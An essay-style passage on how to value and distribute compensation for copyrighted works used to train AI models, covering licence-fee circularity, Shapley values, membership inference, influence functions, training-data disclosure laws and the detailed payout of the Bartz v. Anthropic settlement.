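The fee a developer will pay for permission depends on whether it legally needs permission. Leaving aside any charge for access, the most it will pay for a book is

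F = min(v, p × D + L)

Here v is what the book adds to the developer's earnings, p is the chance that a court would require a licence, D is what the court would then award, and L is the cost of defending the case. Suppose v is $8,000, D is $10,000 and L is $500. If the developer thinks it has a 10% chance of losing, it will pay at most $1,500. If it thinks the chance is 60%, it will pay up to $6,500, even though the book adds $8,000 to its earnings in both cases.

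The chance of losing depends in turn on the fees, because a court that counts lost licence fees as market harm will find more of it where companies already buy licences. Stratton, a former lawyer for the American publishers' association, argues that developers therefore avoid signing licences or label them as agreements about access. Smith, who represents news publishers, describes the same practice in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* (2025). Owners have the opposite incentive. Publishers Weekly reported an explicit aim of bringing AI use under licences so that it would not count as fair use. Both sides can therefore influence the prices that a court may later treat as evidence.

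The loop can also push the price down. Suppose a court treats the $1,500 fee as the market price and awards only that. The next developer with a 10% chance of losing will pay at most $650, and the one after that $565. The fee eventually settles at about $556, slightly more than the cost of defending a case. Statutory damages break this loop because the owner of a registered work can choose them instead of damages based on the market fee.

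A court can also set the amount by asking what the parties would have agreed if both had known that a licence was necessary. American patent courts similarly imagine a negotiation in which both sides accept that the patent is valid and that the defendant needs permission to use it. But a copyright court would have few real prices to work from, because companies signed recent AI deals while the law was unsettled. And if training is fair use, permission to train has no market price, although access to the material may still have one.

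### The developer's gain

A court can order disgorgement of the developer's profits instead of estimating a fee. U.S. copyright law lets an owner recover actual losses plus any profits attributable to the infringement and not already counted in those losses. The owner has to prove only the developer's gross revenue, which courts usually limit to revenue with some connection to the infringement. The developer then has to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from other sources.

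Profit is hard to measure even for one company in one quarter. Nolan reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million on lower revenue the quarter before. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, but also on $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation programme. Leaving out those charges and stock-based pay gives a profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.6 billion. It would be odd for an author's payment to depend on the length of the company's computing contracts. The company's market value may be a better measure of its gain, but it also reflects investors' hopes for products the company has not yet built.

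Even if everyone agrees on the profit, somebody has to decide how much of it came from the books. A developer might earn $100 million with its computers and a licensed library, $10 million with the computers and only free text, and nothing without computers. Losing the library would reduce its earnings by $90 million, and losing the computers would reduce them by $100 million. Those amounts add up to $190 million, which is more than the developer earns, so it cannot pay each supplier the full amount its product adds. Including engineers and other data makes the problem worse. For similar books, however, the amounts each book adds on its own sum to much less than what the books add together.

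The value of data also varies between developers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain that it depends on what other data the buyer holds and what the buyer wants to do. A library that greatly improves one model may add little to another that has already learned from most of the web. Developers can sometimes use computing power to generate artificial data in place of human writing, but researchers do not yet know how much human writing this can replace.

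The developer's spending on each input does not show how to divide the gain among them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Computing is expensive partly because suppliers can refuse to provide it without payment, whereas developers took most of their text for free. Dividing the gain by spending would therefore assume that the free data contributed nothing, which is the point in dispute.

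A narrower measure is the money the developer saved. Since Anthropic had won on training, one could argue that its only wrongful gain came from pirating copies it could have bought. At an assumed $20 each, the listed books would have cost $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement, plus the cost of scanning them.

### The contributor's loss

The same $9.6 million is also a narrow measure of the owners' losses, if each pirated copy replaced one sale. A broader measure adds the licence fee that the developer should have paid, which raises the circularity problem again. The broadest measure also adds sales lost to AI-written books, but the authors who sued Meta had no good evidence of such losses.

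Contributors' losses often don't match how useful their work was. The owner of an out-of-print textbook may have lost nothing, even if the model learned a lot of chemistry from it. An illustrator may lose most of a year's income to a model that would have been just as good without their drawings. Measuring losses makes sense if the purpose is to help people whom AI displaces, but it would be a poor way to share a joint gain.

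News publishers usually measure their loss by the visits they miss when a chatbot answers a question without sending the reader to their site. Brookings reports that click-through rates from AI systems had fallen about sixfold by the end of 2025, and that the drop was proportionally larger for publishers with licensing deals. It considers lost visits too narrow a measure, because journalism also improves a model's language, reasoning and factual accuracy. But those improvements benefit the developer, so they should count toward the developer's gain rather than the publisher's loss.

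Lost visits are also a questionable measure of harm from past training, since many result from articles that the chatbot looks up now. The authors who settled with Anthropic kept their claims over the model's outputs, so a total for that settlement should leave out harm from those outputs. Otherwise, Anthropic could pay for the same harm twice.

### A share of revenue

A percentage of revenue is a natural way to share a joint gain because the payment grows if the product succeeds. It also avoids arguments over what counts as profit. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes. One per cent of that is about $810 million, or about $1,680 for each listed book if nobody else were paid, but the books' rights holders would have to share it with the people behind the news, code and forum posts in the training data.

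Existing deals give little guidance on the right percentage. Jia and colleagues found that only six of 73 deals shared revenue with the people who created the data. Only one of the six had a published amount, $2,500.

A payment set as a percentage of revenue depends heavily on which period's revenue is used. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue would have been $14 million for the third quarter of 2025 and $170 million for the same quarter of 2026. The $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay was more than a quarter's revenue at the time of the agreement, but only about a week's revenue by October 2026. Authors who take an early lump sum miss out on such growth, but they still get paid if the company later fails.

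Revenue is also a poor measure of benefits that users get cheaply or for free. A developer that gives its model away would owe nothing, however much the model learned from other people's work. Price cuts also lower the payment unless usage grows enough to offset them. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million.

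A charge set as a percentage of revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with lower margins. At Anthropic's adjusted profit margin of 15%, a charge of 1% of revenue would take about a fifteenth of the profit. For a competitor with a 2% margin, it would take half.

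## Tracing contributions and dividing the money

After settling on a total, the payer has to find out whose works trained the model and decide how much each person gets. Developers rarely publish lists of their training data, and nobody can yet reliably measure how much a single work contributed to a large model.

### Records, lawsuits and disclosure laws

Good records are the best evidence of whose work was used in training. Shutterstock, a stock photography company that also licenses its library to AI developers, keeps a database of every item it has put into a training data set since it began selling them in 2021, so it can look up whom to pay. A developer that scraped the web has file names and web addresses, which often don't identify an owner, and it has little reason to show them to people who might sue.

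A plaintiff can obtain such records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The list of books in the Anthropic settlement came out of a lawsuit. But discovery starts only after the plaintiff has paid for lawyers and, usually, defeated an early motion to dismiss. Confidentiality orders often stop the lawyers from telling outsiders what they found.

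Legislators have tried to make some of this information public. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

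Regulators gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026. That week AIAL, a research group in Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The group graded 38 of the 39 summaries it found, mostly giving them a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. Under the official template, companies should say which internet domains they crawled, but none had named the websites, so the summaries are of little use to website owners. Most companies said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could check which pages it contained. The grades reflect the group's own reading of the law, and the regulator may be more lenient.

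California's equivalent, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022. Developers must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of their data sets, the approximate amount of data and whether any of it is copyrighted. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law does not expressly require a list of individual works. OpenAI's disclosure names only broad groups, such as public material and data from partners. An illustrator might learn which data set to search, but not whether it contained a particular drawing.

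The developer xAI is challenging even this much disclosure, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech and exposes trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November.

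### Testing the model for traces of a work

Contributors who cannot see the training records can test the model. If a chatbot continues an obscure novel word for word for several pages, it almost certainly learned from a copy. Most works leave no such obvious trace, so researchers have developed membership inference, a family of statistical tests for whether a particular item was in a model's training data.

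The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to do slightly better on text they were trained on. But a model also predicts clichés and legal boilerplate well, even in documents it was not trained on. In stronger tests, researchers therefore train many similar models, some with the text and some without it, and check which group the original model resembles more.

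Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such comparison models. They measured success by the probability that the test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Under realistic training conditions, their best result was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters. On their largest model, with about a billion parameters, they got 0.553, barely better than guessing. Each test used 128 comparison models, and nobody could afford to train that many for a leading chatbot.

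Text is easier to detect when a model trains on it more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the text, instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. So a book that a developer used several times is easier to detect than a web page it used once.

A test can also approve mostly false claims if few of the submitted works were in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submitted texts were in the training data. A test that catches half of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would approve 50 valid claims and 495 invalid ones. This imaginary test is better than any that Hayes and colleagues achieved under realistic conditions. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar problem with the method Hayes and colleagues used. When the researchers assumed that few of the tested items were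 in the training data, and tested models trained not to memorise, the share of positive results that were correct fell substantially from nearly all. They recommend using the test to rank items by how likely they seem to have been in the training data.

It is easier to test whether a model was trained on a whole collection than on a single item. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers now add up weak signals from many items in a data set. This could help a newspaper show that a developer used its archive, but it won't help somebody who wrote one comment.

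It can also be unclear what counts as part of the training data. A developer might never have copied a novel but still have trained on reviews that quote it at length. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text may overlap heavily with the training data without being in it, and that a lightly reworded copy in the data may no longer match the original. Whoever designs the payment has to decide whether quotations and paraphrases count, because no statistical test can settle that.

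### Works whose owners nobody can find

Even a complete list of works would not identify everyone to pay. Publishers close, authors die and leave their copyrights to relatives who don't know they own them, and forum users delete their accounts. Lawyers call a copyrighted work an orphan work if nobody can identify or find its owner. Finding the author of an anonymous post could also expose someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

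The payer has to decide what to do with money owed to owners who can't be found. In Britain's licensing scheme for orphan works, the user first searches for the owner and then pays a fee to the government, which holds it for eight years in case the owner appears. An AI fund could work similarly, but what happens to the money after the deadline affects how hard people search. If it returns to the developer, the developer saves money by searching badly. If it goes to the owners who did come forward, they also gain from a bad search. Having someone independent do the search and spending the unclaimed money on something like grants for writers would avoid both problems, though the missing owners would still get nothing.

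### Equal shares, length and use

The simplest way to divide a total is to pay the same amount for every work, which is roughly how the Anthropic settlement works. Anyone can check the calculation, and it costs almost nothing to run. But a twenty-page pamphlet earns as much as a nine-hundred-page history. Paying by the word would fix this, but a 100-word poem would then earn a thousandth of what a 100,000-word novel earns, and neither rule takes account of quality.

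Payment can also depend on use, which might be measured by how often a developer trained on a work or how popular the work is with human customers. Adobe has paid contributors to its stock library an annual bonus tied to Firefly, its family of models for generating images and video. It bases the 2026 bonus on the items it considered for training over twelve months and on how many licences it sold for them in the same period. Sales are easy to count and give some indication of quality, but a photograph of a sunset can sell well and still add very little to a model's training if the library already contains thousands of similar ones.

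Shutterstock's Contributor Fund pays each contributor in proportion to how much of the content and metadata (descriptions and keywords) in its licensed data sets came from them. Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images — and compensate artists* reported that the company licensed images to OpenAI in 2021 for training the image generator DALL-E 2. Shutterstock first issued earnings from these data sets to contributors in the last quarter of 2022, which makes the fund one of the few working examples of retroactive payment without a lawsuit. Contributors receive an average royalty of 20% of what Shutterstock earns from data licences. The company pools the money and pays it out whenever enough has accumulated.

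Since January 2023, contributors have been able to keep their work out of future data sets, and Shutterstock reports that only about 1% have done so. This could mean that contributors are satisfied with the fund or that few know about the setting. The company reports that the fund has paid hundreds of thousands of artists, but not how much they typically received. As a rough guide, a $10 million licence would put $2 million into the fund at the average rate. If 200,000 artists shared it, they would get $10 each on average.

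The volume of a person's work does not measure how much it added to the model. Weighting payments by that contribution would favour people with unusual or high-quality work, but it could leave others with too little to make participating worthwhile. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) finds both effects in an economic model of a creative platform. The risk that people leave matters only for future works, not for past training.

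### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group produces together. In his method, contributors join the group one at a time, and each is credited with the amount they add to what the earlier arrivals could already produce. A contributor's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of arrival.

Suppose A and B are two similar archives of medical articles, and C is a set of sample conversations that teaches a model to answer questions. A model trained on A alone earns $4 million, and so does one trained on B alone. C alone earns nothing. A and B together earn $5 million, either archive with C earns $6 million, and all three earn $9 million. There are six possible orders, with amounts in millions of dollars:

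| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

So A and B receive $3.5 million each and C receives $2 million. Written as a formula, contributor i's value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

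where n is the number of contributors, v(S) is what a group S can earn, and the sum runs over every group that does not include i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

A and B are near-duplicates, so whichever is added second contributes little unless C is there too. C is a complement, worthless alone but valuable with either archive. Paying each data set what it earns alone would give C nothing. Paying each what the developer would lose without it would give $3 million each to A and B and $4 million to C, which is more than the $9 million available. If A and B were identical and there were no C, this second rule would give both nothing, because the developer could drop either one without losing anything. The Shapley value would give them $2 million each.

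Shapley values always add up to the total, so they don't count the same earnings twice. For the developer that earned $100 million with its computers and a licensed library, but only $10 million without the library, the computers' value is $55 million and the library's is $45 million.

Some contributors may still have reason to complain, since A receives $3.5 million but could have earned $4 million alone. No division of the $9 million would satisfy everyone. Paying A and B $4 million each would leave $1 million for C, so A and C would together receive $5 million, less than the $6 million they could have earned without B. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) proposes a different rule, the least core, which makes the largest such shortfall as small as possible. Here it gives the same division. These complaints are weaker for past training, because contributors can no longer take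 their data and leave.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing. An exact calculation requires training a model for every possible group of contributors to find out what each group would produce. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. For the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement, the number of groups has about 145,000 digits. Researchers can sample random orders of contributors instead of trying every order, but they still have to train many models.

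### Royalties based on Shapley values

*Computational Copyright* (2023) had already suggested paying musicians royalties according to how much their recordings contributed to AI-generated music. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, introduced the Shapley value as a way to calculate such royalties. When a customer buys a picture x, they define what a group S of copyright owners contributed to it as

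v(S) = log [p_S(x) / p_∅(x)]

Here p_S(x) measures how likely a model trained on public-domain material and the group's works is to generate that picture, and p_∅(x) is the same measure for a model trained on the public-domain material alone. Each owner's royalty is proportional to their Shapley value, with negative values counted as zero. If one painter's value is 3 and the other painters' values add up to 1, that painter gets 75 cents of each dollar of royalties.

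Wang and colleagues tested this on Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They trained an image generator on other artists' paintings, then trained it further on different combinations of the four. The painter whose style a picture resembled received the largest share, and pictures in a mixed style produced mixed shares. They also tried a small language model with five collections of text. For a medical abstract, the medical collections had the highest values, and the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

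These results are encouraging, but four famous painters with distinct styles are an easy case. When a picture had little to do with any of the four, they received almost equal shares. Wang and colleagues consider this appropriate because no painter gets a disproportionate amount. But the four would then split a full royalty for a picture that hardly used their work, unless the developer paid less when their total contribution was small.

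Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners. Small contributors would receive tiny shares that could vary by chance from one training run to the next. The scheme could therefore suit a few large record labels but not millions of forum posters.

Later researchers have tried to make such payments more practical. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) designs contracts for AI-generated music that pay for a creator's whole catalogue instead of each song and allow for errors in the estimates. *AME* (2026) extends the Shapley value to other kinds of contributors, such as those who supply the base model. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) reduces by a factor of up to nine the computing needed to credit the sources that an AI search engine retrieves. But crediting those sources is much easier than crediting training data, because anyone can remove one web page from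 a search and run the search again.

### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if the developer removed one item from the training data and trained again. It uses calculations on the finished model instead of actually retraining it:

I(z, q) = ∇L(θ; q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ; z)

Here z is the training item and q is the output. Each ∇L determines how training on that text would change the parameters θ. If z and q would change the parameters in similar directions, learning z probably made the model more likely to produce q, and the score is high. The Hessian, H, describes how ∇L changes with θ, and so corrects for some directions being more sensitive than others.

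For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The crudest method ignores H and compares the nudges directly. Others, such as K-FAC and TRAK, replace H with something smaller. The formula also assumes that training continued until the error reached a minimum, but developers of large models rarely train that long.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the scores identify the right material. They trained small language models with and without sentences containing a certain fact or grammatical pattern, and kept the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those they had removed. The share was up to 86% for the easiest grammatical pattern, but at most 35% for facts, or 26% for a model trained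 on Wikipedia. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, many of the high-scoring sentences mentioned Paris but did not include the fact.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be real influences, since a model can learn about Paris from sentences that never mention France. But payments based on the scores could miss the person who reported a fact. The problem remains in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who tested models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

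Repetition makes news especially hard to trace, because hundreds of sites may carry the same story. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Keyword search did well throughout, but the invented facts contained unusual words that made them easy to search for.

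Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the way the usual methods average a document's score over every word, when only a few words state the fact. When they counted only the highest-scoring words and gave more weight to words the model already predicts confidently, the share of the right documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Part of this improvement carried over to an independent benchmark. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works on the full training data of a leading chatbot.

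Developers could also lower the scores themselves. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, trained a small model on twenty old books and treated fifteen as works whose authors were owed money. Payments based on TRAK initially gave these authors 72 cents of every dollar. The researchers then trained the model further on the fifteen books while making it partly unlearn the other five. The authors' share fell to 26 cents, even though an AI judge matched the output to the right book more often than before.

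This happens because a text the model predicts well produces only a small nudge, and influence scores depend partly on the size of the nudge. So a model that learns a book better can appear to rely on it less. The manipulation also reduced the model's accuracy at predicting new passages from the authors' books from 68% to 48%. With LoGra, another way of estimating influence, the authors' share fell only to 60 cents. The experiment does not show that a company could do this to a large model with little expense or loss of accuracy, but it is a good reason not to let a company's bill depend on a score that its own engineers can change.

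### Tiny payments, copies and intermediaries

Precise shares are of little use if the payments are too small to send. If a developer divided $810 million equally among the roughly five billion images in LAION-5B, the payment would be about 16 cents per image. Checking someone's identity, collecting a tax form and making a bank transfer could easily cost more. Companies often set a minimum payout for this reason. Adobe normally requires a balance of $25, but cut this to $1 for three months for contributors who received the 2026 bonus. A high minimum leaves small sums with the company, but lowering it means spending more of the money on processing. Equal payments to a whole population would at least avoid the cost of tracing works.

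A scheme that pays by volume also encourages people to submit more items, whether or not they are useful. Chaimanowong (2026) warns in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that creators might flood a platform with AI-generated material to increase their share. Adobe's bonus already covers AI-generated images in its library, so a contributor can be paid when images made by one model are used to train another. Adobe does not pay purely by volume, and it may close the account of anyone who inflates their download numbers.

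Shapley values don't prevent this either. Suppose two owners have identical data, and either copy is enough to earn $4 million. Each owner receives $2 million. If one of them submits a second copy under another name, the three copies receive about $1.33 million each, so the cheat collects about $2.67 million and the honest owner's payment falls by a third. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that, when contributors' data overlaps in this way, copying never reduces the cheat's total payment and can increase it.

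One defence is to group copies and paraphrases together before dividing the money, as *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proposes. An owner could still gain by splitting different works among several companies. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the Shapley value that removes this gain. Retroactive payments are also harder to exploit, because nobody can add copies to a data set after training has finished. People can still make false claims or split their holdings, and anyone who expects another payment in future has a reason to start copying now.

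An intermediary can also end up with the money. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) examines a company that copies other people's data and sells it as part of a package. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the more copies the company makes, the more it earns and the less the original creators receive. The paper proposes counting the creators' data before the company's in every order used to calculate the value, so a company that only copies gets nothing.

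This doesn't help when the intermediary holds the rights or controls the contract. At its average royalty rate, Shutterstock keeps 80% of what it earns from data licences. Some of that pays for useful work, such as finding buyers and keeping the records needed to pay contributors, but contributors cannot easily judge whether 80% is reasonable. A developer could require intermediaries to pass on a fixed share and let an auditor check that they do. This would be difficult for a forum even if its owner agreed, because the owner would first have to ask millions of users for their payment details.

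## Paying through a lawsuit settlement

Anthropic's settlement with book authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the largest attempt so far to find the owners of copied works and pay them. In fifteen months, the lawyers and an outside administrator listed nearly half a million books, traced most of the owners and began paying them. Most of the documents are public, so the settlement is unusually easy to check. Record companies, by contrast, have settled their AI cases in private. The facial recognition company Clearview AI settled a lawsuit by offering a stake in the company.

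### The claim that survived

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. According to their lawyers' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, 2026), Anthropic disclosed during the lawsuit that it had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Judge Alsup's fair use ruling in June 2025 left the authors with a claim over those copies. In July he certified a class, which let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in the downloaded books and met certain conditions. He set a trial for 1 December. An earlier round of mediation had failed, but the two sides agreed terms on 25 August, while Anthropic was trying to appeal.

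Anthropic was therefore paying for pirated copies, not for training as such. Anthropic also states in the agreement that no part of either pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported that Anthropic was paying for having trained its Claude chatbot on the pirated copies, and many readers probably understood the deal that way. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the best-known payment for training data was for copies that none of Anthropic's commercial models had learned from. Claude may still have learned from many of the same titles through the copies that Anthropic bought and scanned. The authors' lawyers had negotiated a procedure for inspecting training data, but no trial tested the statement.

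### From seven million files to 482,460 books

The lawsuit accused Anthropic of copying as many as seven million titles, according to Publishers Weekly. The final list of eligible books, the Works List, contains about 7% of that number. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, the identification numbers that publishers and Amazon use. Its copyright also had to be registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

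These conditions mean that a single trial could cover hundreds of thousands of books without separate evidence about each one. Timely registration allows an owner to claim statutory damages, and registration within five years makes a court presume that the certificate names the right owner.

Anthropic had no organized list of owners, so the authors' lawyers and experts spent thousands of hours matching the pirated files with other records. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion for up to 500,000 books and $3,000 for each book beyond that. It could also add books to the lawyers' draft list, and it had a good reason to, because about 17,500 more would have cost it nothing and each would have ended another potential claim. The lawyers argue that the list must be fairly complete because Anthropic did not add those books. This argument is persuasive for books that met the conditions for inclusion,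 although some objectors disputed how the list treated books registered in groups.

The conditions themselves excluded far more books. Several Italian publishers asked the court to add their books. Some American authors discovered that their publishers had never registered their work. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* suggests that these authors may be able to sue the publisher if their contract required it to register the book, and reports that Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost.

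An eligible book could also have a contributor with no claim. The class includes "beneficial" owners, who have given up the copyright but still earn royalties from it, such as a novelist who assigned it to a publisher. According to the Authors Guild's advice to authors, a translator who took a single fee gets nothing, even if the translation is on the list.

The court reassured the owners of excluded books that they kept all their claims. But without statutory damages, an owner who registered too late might recover little more than the price of a paperback. Owners must also normally sue within three years. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) says the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. The court refused to consider those objections because only class members may object, so the people who stood to gain least from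 suing separately had no say in the deal.

### Notice, opting out and claiming

A class settlement binds people who may never have heard of the case, so the court has to check that the lawyers made a serious effort to tell them. The administrator, JND, collected addresses from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial databases. It sent letters or emails to 594,945 possible class members, and 506,194 of them received a notice that did not bounce. Together, they were connected to 99.5% of the listed books.

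The administrator expected its work to cost about $15 million, or $34 for each book eventually claimed. That is reasonable when a book earns about $3,000.

Owners had until 9 February 2026 to opt out and keep their right to sue. They filed 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 books, or 0.37% of the list. Few owners had a strong financial reason to opt out. Someone with an even chance of winning a separate case would have needed an award of more than $6,250 a book, over eight times the ordinary statutory minimum, to do better on average, even before legal fees. The low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence that owners thought $3,000 was fair, since many may have thought they could not get more.

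According to Hachette's *Anthropic Settlement Claims Process FAQs*, if any rightsholder in a book opts out, nobody else can claim for that book. A co-author who opted out to seek a trial could therefore leave the other author without a payment.

The court was strict about late requests to opt out. It turned down Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer who asked to opt out in June after the administrator had sent three notices. It made an exception for the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who reads Spanish, couldn't understand the notice and had suffered a stroke. It made another for her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, who was a week late and had never received a notice. Esquivel and Castells have since joined lawsuits by about 100 authors and publishers who opted out, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*.

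Owners who stayed in the settlement had until 30 March to claim. Eleven days before the deadline, they had claimed about 55% of the books. By 16 April, claims covered 440,490 books, or 91.3%. The Authors Guild puts the typical claim rate in class actions at around 10%. The late increase is consistent with the lawyers' expectation that some of the largest owners had yet to file.

Claims in Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement cover 91.3% of the books, but this rate does not show how many authors will get money. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Historic $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Gets Judge’s OK* quotes Anthropic's deputy general counsel, who misstated the figure as more than 91% of the authors and publishers. One publisher can claim thousands of books, and Bloomsbury alone has 14,087 titles on the list. Authors who never filed can also receive a payment if a co-owner names them in a valid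 claim.

Nobody claimed about 42,000 of the books. Some of their owners opted out of the settlement, but the owners of the remaining 40,000 or so gave up their legal claims against Anthropic and will receive nothing. Some may be dead or out of business, and others may have ignored an email that looked like a scam. Their share goes to the owners who filed claims.

### Objections and fees

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Alsup, held a hearing on 14 May 2026 and approved the settlement on 20 July. The US District Court for the Northern District of California counted 54 objections or comments, a few of which supported the deal. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports 53 objections. The judge overruled every objection.

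The most common complaint from class members was that $3,000 was too little compared with the statutory maximum of $150,000. The court replied that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing. Even a victory could have meant years of appeals, and a judge might have cut a verdict of many billions as unconstitutionally large. At an earlier hearing, Alsup had said that damages might have come to "$1 or $5 or $10", since Anthropic could lawfully have bought a used book for $1 and scanned it. These arguments support calling the settlement a good result for the authors, but only compared with what they might have won in court.

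Other objectors wanted Anthropic to name its sources in Claude's answers, set up a licensing scheme, stop training on scanned books or delete its models. The court held these requests went beyond the settlement. A judge reviewing a class settlement can approve or reject it but cannot normally add terms, so anyone who wanted a remedy the lawyers had not negotiated needed a different case. Two objectors feared the dispute process would favour publishers. The judge said the court had already checked the credentials of Theodore Cheng, the special master who will decide those disputes, and found no conflict of interest.

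Objections to the lawyers' fees had more practical effect, although the judge overruled them as well. The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, and later for 12.5%. The judge instead calculated the value of the hours they had worked or expected to work at their normal rates, which was $27.1 million, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reward the result and the risk of earning nothing. The final fee was $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund, which leaves about $450 more for each claimed book than the original request would have. The judge also held back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers report on how the money was distributed, and cut the awards to the three lead authors from $50,000 each to $15,000.

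Three appeals followed in August. Two came from law firms that wanted part of the fee, and the third came from a class member unhappy with the registration requirement, the size of the payments and the fees. None stopped the first payments in November.

### What one book earns

Anthropic agreed to pay in four instalments. It owed $300 million within a week of preliminary approval, which Alsup gave in September 2025, and another $300 million within a week of final approval. Two payments of $450 million each were due by September 2026 and September 2027, or earlier if the company raised enough money. Owners therefore depended on Anthropic's ability to pay for up to two years, although they earned interest on the later payments. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which brought the last payment forward. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, calculates that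 it is due around 19 December.

The first payments to owners went out in the week of 23 November. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, which the administrator runs, describes the first instalment as about 70% of each award and gives no amount in dollars on its home page. The Authors Guild gives the amount as $2,203.56 a book. This can be checked against the fund:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
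| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses so far | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration and later expenses | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three lead authors | −$45,000 |
| Left for owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per claimed book (440,490 books) | About $3,127 |

The two figures are consistent. Anthropic's first three instalments add up to $1.05 billion, or 70% of the fund, and 70% of $3,127 is $2,189. The actual payment of $2,203.56 is about $14 higher. Across all the claimed books, the difference is roughly $6 million, which interest on the fund could easily explain. If the payment is exactly 70% of the award, the full amount will be about $3,148. Owners can expect another $920 to $950 a book, and perhaps slightly more if the administrator does not spend its whole reserve.

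Each award is around $270 higher because some books went unclaimed. The same money divided among all 482,460 listed books would have come to about $2,855 per book.

### Authors and publishers

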